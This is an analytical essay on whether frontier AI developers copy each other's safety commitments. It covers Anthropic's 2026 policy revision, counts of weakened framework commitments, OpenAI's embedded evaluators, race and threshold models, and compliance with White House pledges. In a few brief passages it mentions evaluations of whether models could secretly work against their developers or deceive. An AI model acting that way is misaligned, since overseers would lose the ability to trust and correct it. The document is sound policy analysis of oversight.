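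Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial hasn't shown whether the risk is high, so the company can't make a strong case that others should act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic thought the highest safety requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone.

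Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, defends it more bluntly. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He also thinks the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced the company to stop development, with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He preferred to change the commitment early and explain why, rather than at the last minute, which he thought would send rivals a worse signal.

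Anthropic officially argues that developers face a collective action problem, in which safeguards make sense for each company only if the others adopt them too. Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

If rivals would follow a credible first move, Anthropic may have lost a chance to get others to pause when it stopped being willing to pause itself. If Karnofsky is right, a pause would have persuaded nobody. But then Anthropic's conditional promise to strengthen its safeguards would also do little, because rivals that see a competitor's restraint as an opportunity won't meet the condition unless a law forces them to.

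GovAI reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and it preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to retreat from their own commitments, especially on pausing deployment.

### Most revisions weaken something

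To check whether that happened, we need to know how much developers weaken their frameworks anyway. Zhu's September 2026 study of revisions is the best source, covering 43 versions of the frameworks and each developer's own account of what it changed. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions.

For each revision, Zhu matched every commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. A change counted only if it affected what the commitment required, such as who had to act or what test result would trigger action. Zhu then compared each change with the developer's changelog or announcement to see whether someone who read only that account would learn what had changed and in which direction.

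Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. That percentage alone makes the retreat look more one-sided than it was, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to 48% (230 of 479 changes). Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't necessarily make up for a lost promise to pause.

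Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These figures include changes where the developer mentioned the general topic but not what happened to the commitment. If only complete omissions count, the rates are similar, at 33% and 30%. So developers seem about equally likely to mention the topic of either kind of change, but less likely to say what changed when they weaken a commitment.

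A Claude model first classified the changes, other runs and two other Claude models checked its work, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No other person classified the documents. The two other models agreed closely with the final classifications on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. The finding about the direction of changes is therefore more reliable than the one about unannounced changes. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policies make up a large part of the data, but anyone can check the classifications against the published quotations.

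A general drift towards weaker commitments isn't yet evidence that developers copy each other's retreats. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 was the first to any framework in the study, so it had no rival's retreat to follow. Even so, 47 of the 57 existing commitments that changed in substance (82%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. One of them was its commitment to pause when it couldn't meet its safety requirements, which became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

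Developers had many reasons to weaken their frameworks that were unrelated to what their rivals did. They wrote the first versions before anyone had tried to follow such a policy, and some promises proved impractical. As models improved, they came closer to the thresholds, and promises that had once been free began to cost money. New laws and a less sympathetic government also affected several companies at once, so it is hard to tell whether developers copied one another or responded to the same pressures, which is the reflection problem again.

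Unannounced changes should also be harder to copy, because rivals would have to compare the old and new versions line by line to notice them. But a company that wanted an excuse to retreat might well do that.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic down?

Five other developers published revised frameworks in 2026. The table uses Zhu's counts, which run to the end of July.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
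|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| All five | 61 | 41 | 95 |

Leaving out additions, 61 of 102 changes (60%) were for the worse, compared with 66 of 87 (76%) in the revisions that developers other than Anthropic made before 2026. If Anthropic's retreat had led many others to retreat, the share should have risen, but it fell. The comparison is rough because different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Microsoft's revision also came out in the same month as Anthropic's, so Microsoft had probably drafted it already.

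Some individual changes do resemble what GovAI feared. Meta had promised not to release a model rated high-risk in its tests. It now allows release if safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level, and it announced this change. xAI had set a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. It replaced the limit with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable, and published no account of what it had changed.

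But Anthropic's closest rivals did not follow its retreat. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened. OpenAI published no new version of its Preparedness Framework between February and the end of July, but version 2 had taken it sixteen months, so a reaction could still come.

In Thöni and Gächter's laboratory experiment, workers followed a colleague who did less but barely followed one who did more. If companies behaved the same way, rivals should have found Anthropic's retreat easy to follow. But a self-interested rival had little reason to react yet. Anthropic had withdrawn promises about future models while keeping its current safeguards, so other developers' safeguards put them at no greater competitive disadvantage in March than in January. The lack of a clear reaction therefore fits the strategic explanation better than conformity, because a conformist would care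 about the published promise as well as its effect on competition.

### A pledge that OpenAI matched within hours

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he wanted leading developers to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

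Altman responded within a few hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also posted their agreement, but agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to letting evaluators in. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk qualified his support, adding that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns.

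This is much better evidence of influence than the order in which developers published frameworks, because Altman named the idea he was adopting, and did so the day Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI may have been close to a similar decision anyway. After the Hugging Face break-in that July, it had let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate on site for a total of six days. Altman also said people at OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. A few days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, which increased the pressure on the whole industry. These events explain why OpenAI was receptive, but Anthropic's pledge almost certainly determined the timing and wording of the promise OpenAI made that Saturday, even if OpenAI would have promised something similar later.

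Altman's motive is less clear. He had no time to learn whether embedded evaluators worked, so social learning could have played only a small part. Amodei's essay may have persuaded him, in which case Anthropic's decision to go first added little. He may also have worried that OpenAI, which had just had the most serious incident in the industry, would look bad if it refused access that Anthropic was offering. Investors were watching too, because Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in the year. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst, told TheWrap that "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". Even a selfish developer might match a rival's pledge to keep its credibility with investors.

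### Why nobody pledged to slow down alone

Amodei also wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but he didn't commit Anthropic to doing so alone. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, with help from their governments.

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, whereas one that lets evaluators in takes on about the same burden whether or not its rivals do likewise. It has to find desks for the evaluators, spend staff time answering their questions, and accept some risk of leaks and embarrassing reports. Its payoff from letting them in is therefore close to independent of what rivals do, apart from the effect of outsiders comparing developers.

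In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out how strong that second disincentive could be. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. They are trying to get from a model that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there sooner shortens the wait and improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. But it also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three.

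Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. If a single rule binds every laboratory, they should accept the delay as long as $V$ exceeds the monthly discount rate $r$, because no one's odds of winning the prize change when everyone slows down together. A laboratory that chooses its own speed accepts the delay only if

$$V > Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than $r$ because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With three laboratories, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 7.5\%$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

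When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

Suppose all three laboratories pledge to go at the common-rule speed, but nothing enforces the pledge. At that speed, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that would make a laboratory wait by choice. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory that broke the pledge would at first gain about 2.7% of its expected value for each month it saved. This is 0.25% from waiting less plus 2.5% from better odds of the prize, minus 0.08% for its own share of the extra hazard. For a company worth $2 trillion, the valuation that TheWrap says Anthropic is aiming for, the gain would be more than $50 billion for each month saved. A laboratory's preference for acting like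 its peers would have to be extremely strong to keep it from breaking the pledge.

A laboratory that slowed down alone would still reduce the risk. If one goes at the common-rule speed, Gan finds that the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The rivals' reaction accounts for only 4 percentage points of that drop, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% without it. They slow down out of self-interest, because with one competitor far behind, each is already more likely to win and gains less from a further head start. If the prize were smaller, they might instead respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

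In the model, only the prize makes one laboratory's best speed depend on another's. Without it, the model becomes the shared-benefit case from the two-developer example, and the risk would be 12%. Each laboratory would use 0.33% of its computing power on capabilities whatever the others did, so they would all be slow without copying each other.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the fierce race is an assumption of the model. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a risk of 25%, the racing threshold falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the common-rule threshold. Each laboratory in the model must also choose one speed for the whole period. Real developers could threaten to speed up again if a rival broke its pledge, and that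 threat might help sustain the pledge if they could see each other's progress.

Self-interest is one explanation for why Anthropic acted alone on evaluators but proposed joint action on speed. Concern for others could also explain it, because in Baader and colleagues' experiment, people who cared about the other player, too, cooperated more readily when they had little to lose by it.

### The accord and what OpenAI had done by December

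Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan summarises it, each company agreed to internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop their models.

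In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race. Even if it led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, each would also increase its capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule on speed accompanied the extra safety work.

The accord also makes it harder to tell who is following whom, because all six companies promised some form of outside evaluation at an event the president arranged. If Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia brings in evaluators, the accord will explain the decision at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Anthropic's pledge may have influenced the accord, but if so, it influenced the other companies through the government, as may also have happened with Google DeepMind's first framework.

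OpenAI had made its promise before the accord, so how it carried out that promise is more informative. By October, evaluators and companies had still not settled who would pay for the work or how much access evaluators would get, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had also fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

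On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. If the pilot began with the announcement, it would last until late December, so by the start of that month OpenAI had let evaluators in but had few results.

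The assessors had less access than an employee would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. METR's assessment is less extensive than the one it proposed in October. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

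In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's 12 September promise.

OpenAI may have been cautious about letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid looking worse than Anthropic would also have matched the headline promise quickly while promising little in the details. We would have to compare OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic gives its own evaluators to tell whether OpenAI did less.

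Legal pressure doesn't explain the November agreements well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week, but OpenAI had been negotiating with the assessors since at least October. It may have expected legal trouble by then, and the accord had given it a second reason to go ahead. ITPro suggests that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while OpenAI said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI, but after 29 September OpenAI would have needed outside evaluators to keep its word to the White House even if Anthropic had abandoned its own plan.

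## When does copying last if no strategic reason supports it?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators within hours, but it could drop the evaluators almost as quickly. If using them benefits OpenAI only when its rivals use them too, it will want to keep them for as long as its rivals do. But if it copied Anthropic for another reason, it will keep them only while that reason holds.

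### One missing developer

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds from 0 to 99.

The same arithmetic works for ten developers with thresholds from 0 to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 adopts a safety measure without needing an example. The developer that needs one example then adopts, followed by the developer that needs two, and so on until all ten have adopted. If the second developer needs two examples instead of one, the first still adopts, but nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to one.

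Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a measure reaches all $N$ members of a group only if, for every $L$ from 0 to $N - 1$, more than $L$ members have a threshold of $L$ or less. Otherwise adoption stops at the first $L$ for which this condition fails. The remaining AI companies may therefore still care what others do, even though adoption has plateaued at twelve safety frameworks, because each of them might need thirteen examples. But we could explain almost any adoption record by choosing thresholds afterwards, and Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's article included no empirical test.

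Granovetter's thresholds come from costs and benefits that depend on other people's choices. For example, the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd. That is strategic interdependence, but conformity can also produce thresholds when developers' payoffs do not depend on their peers. Suppose adopting a measure lowers each of ten developers' payoffs by 1 on balance, as in the earlier payoff-independence example, and each also loses 0.25 in discomfort for every peer that chose differently. A developer will then adopt the measure once seven of the other nine have. If adopting lowers the payoff by only 0.2, five are enough. If it lowers the payoff by more than 2.25, no developer will copy the measure.

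The same thresholds determine how many developers can drop a measure before it collapses. If all ten have adopted it, the expensive measure lasts after two drop it but collapses after a third does, while the cheap one lasts even after four drop it.

When thresholds differ, the number of developers that keep the measure depends on which one drops it first. Suppose ten developers, with thresholds of 0 through 9, have all adopted. If the one that needs nine others leaves, the remaining developers each still have eight others, which is enough. But if the developer with a threshold of 0 leaves, the one that needs nine others has only eight and leaves too, then the one that needs eight, and so on until nobody is left. More generally, if the developer with a threshold of $k$ leaves first, $k$ adopters remain after all the resulting departures.

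Anthropic published the first framework, so it is the developer most likely to have had a threshold of 0. In February 2026 it weakened its promises but kept the framework, so we haven't seen what would happen if it dropped the framework completely.

Real decisions don't follow thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes act before reaching their threshold, or fail to act after reaching it, and found that a little randomness often got the group past a gap. Randomness helps a small industry much less. In one setting, someone who is one person short of their threshold has a 45% chance of joining in a group of 100, but only a 12% chance in a group of ten, where one person is a tenth of the group. A gap among AI developers could therefore last a long time.

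### Why effort drifts down

Developers also choose how much effort to put into a measure, and they may not match each other fully, so effort can shrink even if no developer abandons the measure. For example, if each round's effort is 80% of the last round's average, an effort of 10 falls to 8, then 6.4, and reaches about 3.3 after five rounds.

The earlier conformity model shows where the decline ends. With $k = 1$ and $m = 4$, a developer's effort is $0.2b + 0.8p$, where $b$ is the benefit it gets from its own effort and $p$ is its peers' average effort last time. If developers ignored their peers, one with $b = 0$ would make no effort and one with $b = 2$ would choose an effort of 2.

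| Effort after | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason of its own ($b = 0$) | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Some reason of its own ($b = 2$) | 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 2 |

Copying slows the decline, but in the end developers do only what they would have done anyway.

Contributions decline in a similar way in public-goods experiments. *Conditional cooperation* (Gächter, 2006) describes one in which people played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round so that nobody could build a reputation. They gave 40% of their tokens in the first round and 10% in the last, a fall of about 14% a round. Of the participants, 55% were conditional cooperators, who on average gave less than others did, and 23% gave nothing regardless of what others gave. That 23% would have made contributions fall even if everyone else had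 matched the average exactly.

The decline could also have occurred because people gave by mistake at first and then learned to keep their tokens. But the players had filled in contribution tables and stated what they expected others to give in each round. Contributions calculated from those answers also declined, which suggests that imperfect matching was at least part of the cause.

The decline isn't inevitable. In another experiment that Gächter describes, 105 people played a single round, and the experimenters then put the most generous three together, the next three together, and so on. The most generous groups gave almost everything until the second-to-last round. But these groups stayed together for ten rounds, so people could gain by encouraging others to keep giving. Even people who had given nothing in the single round gave something when grouped together, then stopped in the last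 round. Grouping generous people together can help sustain giving, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that effect would last without a strategic reason.

Developers' safety efforts could decline even if each developer wanted to match the others perfectly. Suppose each can see only 80% of what its rivals do, because the rest is internal testing and security work. If each developer matches only what it sees, the numbers are the same as those in the first row of the table.

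### When the evidence changes

In the earlier example of an information cascade, private tests were right two-thirds of the time, and every developer after the first two adopted the measure whatever its own test showed. Such a cascade can look like a firm consensus, but one clear public signal can reverse it.

Suppose twelve developers have adopted a safety measure. A government institute then runs a test that is right 90% of the time and reports that the measure doesn't work. The first two developers were 80% sure that it worked and are now 31% sure. The confidence of a later developer whose own test was favourable falls from 89% to 47%. All twelve would now do better to drop the measure.

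Even a weaker signal could start a reversal. A developer that adopted despite its own unfavourable test is only two-thirds sure that the measure works, so a contrary public test that is right slightly more than two-thirds of the time is enough to change the developer's mind. Dropping the measure also shows rivals that the developer's private test was unfavourable.

Adoption is more likely to last when developers share their evidence. If all twelve developers had published their test results, eight favourable and four unfavourable, they would have been 94% sure that the measure worked. After the institute's negative finding, they would still have been 64% sure and would have kept it.

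Copying among AI developers is fragile because they have little good evidence of how much their safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A serious accident at a company that had carefully followed a widely copied safeguard could persuade all of them at once that the safeguard didn't work. Copying is just as fragile when developers follow each other in not adopting a safeguard, so strong evidence that the safeguard works could make it spread quickly.

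### What helps copying last

Copying is more likely to last if developers can see what their peers do. Conformity and norm following both depend on beliefs about peers, and field experiments support this for individuals. Gächter describes one in which the University of Zurich asked students to donate to two funds for other students. The researchers told 1,000 students that 64% of others had donated in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Both figures were true but came from different periods. Students who heard the higher figure were more likely to give. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI developers. Learning more about peers would also help only if those peers were actually maintaining the safety measure.

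A measure should also last longer if it costs little, as the example with ten conformists shows. The laboratory evidence for this is fairly good, since Baader and colleagues found that people returned cooperation more often when it cost them less. But their games were single decisions in which players' payoffs depended on each other's choices, so they don't show how cost affects copying over several years.

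The conformity model and theories of norm following both imply that a measure should survive after peers lose interest if the company's own staff believe in it, but there is little evidence that this holds for companies. Staff also need some way to object, and many frameworks don't give them one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI at least 75% for letting staff report breaches with protection from retaliation, while most of the other eight scored 10% or less.

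Under both the threshold model and norm following, copying should weaken when a prominent member leaves. Gächter describes an experiment in which one of four players contributed first in each of ten rounds. In the first round, before the other players had seen anyone else's contribution, a generous leader made them expect more of each other. After that, their expectations depended more on what the others had given in the previous round than on the leader's latest contribution. A prominent departure might therefore do the most damage early on, before developers have seen how their peers behave. The evidence from companies is mixed. The banks that left the climate alliance after Goldman Sachs may have been responding to the same political pressure, and AI developers didn't clearly follow Anthropic's retreat.

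The last of the five conditions is that outsiders can check performance. It comes from theories of esteem and coercive pressure and has the best support. Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, had no explicit sanctions for years, and its members didn't reduce pollution faster than other companies. By contrast, groups in laboratory experiments keep contributing when members can punish free riders. But outsiders who can check performance can often also penalize developers, so this condition works partly by giving developers a selfish reason to keep the measure.

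In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators that outsiders could use to grade frameworks from A to F. They hoped such comparisons would promote a race to the top. But a developer could adopt a framework only symbolically, earning a good grade for a document it doesn't follow.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

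Sixteen companies signed a set of eight voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models, securing their weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far each company had kept them.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally for dangerous behaviour. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

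The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed in the first round did much better than those that signed two months later.

| Signatories | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| July 2023, outside the forum | Inflection | 37% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
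| July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%. Four indicators covered the labelling of AI-generated images and audio, and companies that made neither could still get full marks on them. Without those indicators, the July group's lead over the September group is larger, with averages of 64% and 37%.

This is the pattern we would expect if early signatories believed in the commitments and later ones signed mainly to keep up. But the early signatories also include the largest technology companies and the leading AI laboratories, which have big safety and legal teams to do the work and write it up. Six of them belong to a forum that publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply. The one early signatory outside the forum, Inflection, scored below the September average, though it had lost most of its staff by then.

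Some commitments also made little sense for later signatories. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software for designers and businesses, so a promise to protect the weights of powerful models matters less to them than to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably fitted the early group's existing business practices better than the later group's. They doubt that the early group's two extra months made much difference, since both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring.

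The scores also depend on what companies chose to disclose. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which helps advertise them, but only five reported safety evaluations. Others may have run evaluations without publishing them. Without comparable scores from before the commitments, we can't tell how much of this conduct the commitments caused.

### Does the document spread further than the practice?

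*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores documents instead of conduct. The table lists the twelve developers in the order they published their first frameworks and includes each developer's White House score, if it has one.

| Developer | Framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
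| Naver | 10% | – |
| Magic | 11% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |

Companies that adopted frameworks earlier tend to have better ones, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. But this comes largely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them the correlation is 0.26, which could easily be chance among ten companies.

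Among the eight companies with scores for both their frameworks and the White House commitments, the late adopters mostly seem to have promised less and disclosed less. The five that published frameworks in February 2025 average 16% for their frameworks and 60% for the White House commitments, compared with 29% and 80% for the three early adopters. Cohere and Nvidia have the lowest scores of the eight on both measures. The late adopters' frameworks don't look good compared with their conduct, as they should if these companies had copied the document more than the practice.

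This is a weak test because the White House scores cover different commitments, depend on what companies disclose, and stop just before the February frameworks came out. A better test would compare each promise in a framework with what the company then did.

xAI's framework said that it would share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft framework's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could reply that a draft wasn't binding, but this is probably the closest publicly documented case to symbolic adoption.

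G42 is harder to judge. Its framework ranked third, scoring 90% for promising annual external audits and 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, but SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also helped write the framework. SaferAI's researchers point out that a company behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what it publishes. Without access to the audits, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has kept its commitments.

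The frameworks' individual provisions are better evidence of selective copying. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But seven scored zero on internal audits, and only three got any credit for a management committee on risk. Developers that published early and those that published late have both adopted decision procedures more readily than checks on whoever makes the decision. Banks, airlines and nuclear power companies have used such checks for decades, so AI developers wouldn't have to invent them.

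### When a law takes over

A law can keep a copied measure in place when none of the other conditions does. It can also spread a measure when a missing threshold has stopped the copying. In the example where one developer needed to see two adopters instead of one, adoption stopped at a single company. If a law then forces all ten to adopt, each sees nine other adopters, enough to meet every developer's threshold. If the law is later repealed, all ten keep the measure, even though nine would never have adopted it without the law.

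But a law can also replace people's own reasons. Gächter cites evidence that monitoring can crowd out intrinsic motivation, and warns that it may signal distrust and lower people's expectations of each other. He suggests that tax authorities punish large offenders severely and minor ones mildly, so that honest taxpayers don't feel exploited or suspected. He also thinks a society where everyone cheats may need straightforward penalties first.

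The conformity model shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a law requires an effort of 5, and developers are making exactly that effort when the law ends. The table shows their effort afterwards if they keep copying each other as before.

| What the law did to developers' own motivation | Effort five rounds after repeal | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it ($b = 0$) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Left it unchanged ($b = 2$) | 3.0 | 2 |
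| Strengthened it ($b = 5$) | 5.0 | 5 |

The motivation could grow if staff spent years running tests and came to see them as part of doing the job properly. It could shrink if the work moved from safety researchers to a compliance department that did only what the law required.

California's SB 53 could lead developers to keep their safety commitments or to make fewer of them. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. This gives outsiders some power over companies that break their promises, though each fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for a developer large enough to be required to have a framework. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for breaking commitments they haven't made.

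Anthropic has kept its voluntary policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law, so the two can be compared over time. SaferAI's researchers scored the voluntary policy in 2025 because it was the more comprehensive of the two. If the voluntary policy shrinks over the next few years until it contains little that the law doesn't require, the law will probably have started to replace the norm.
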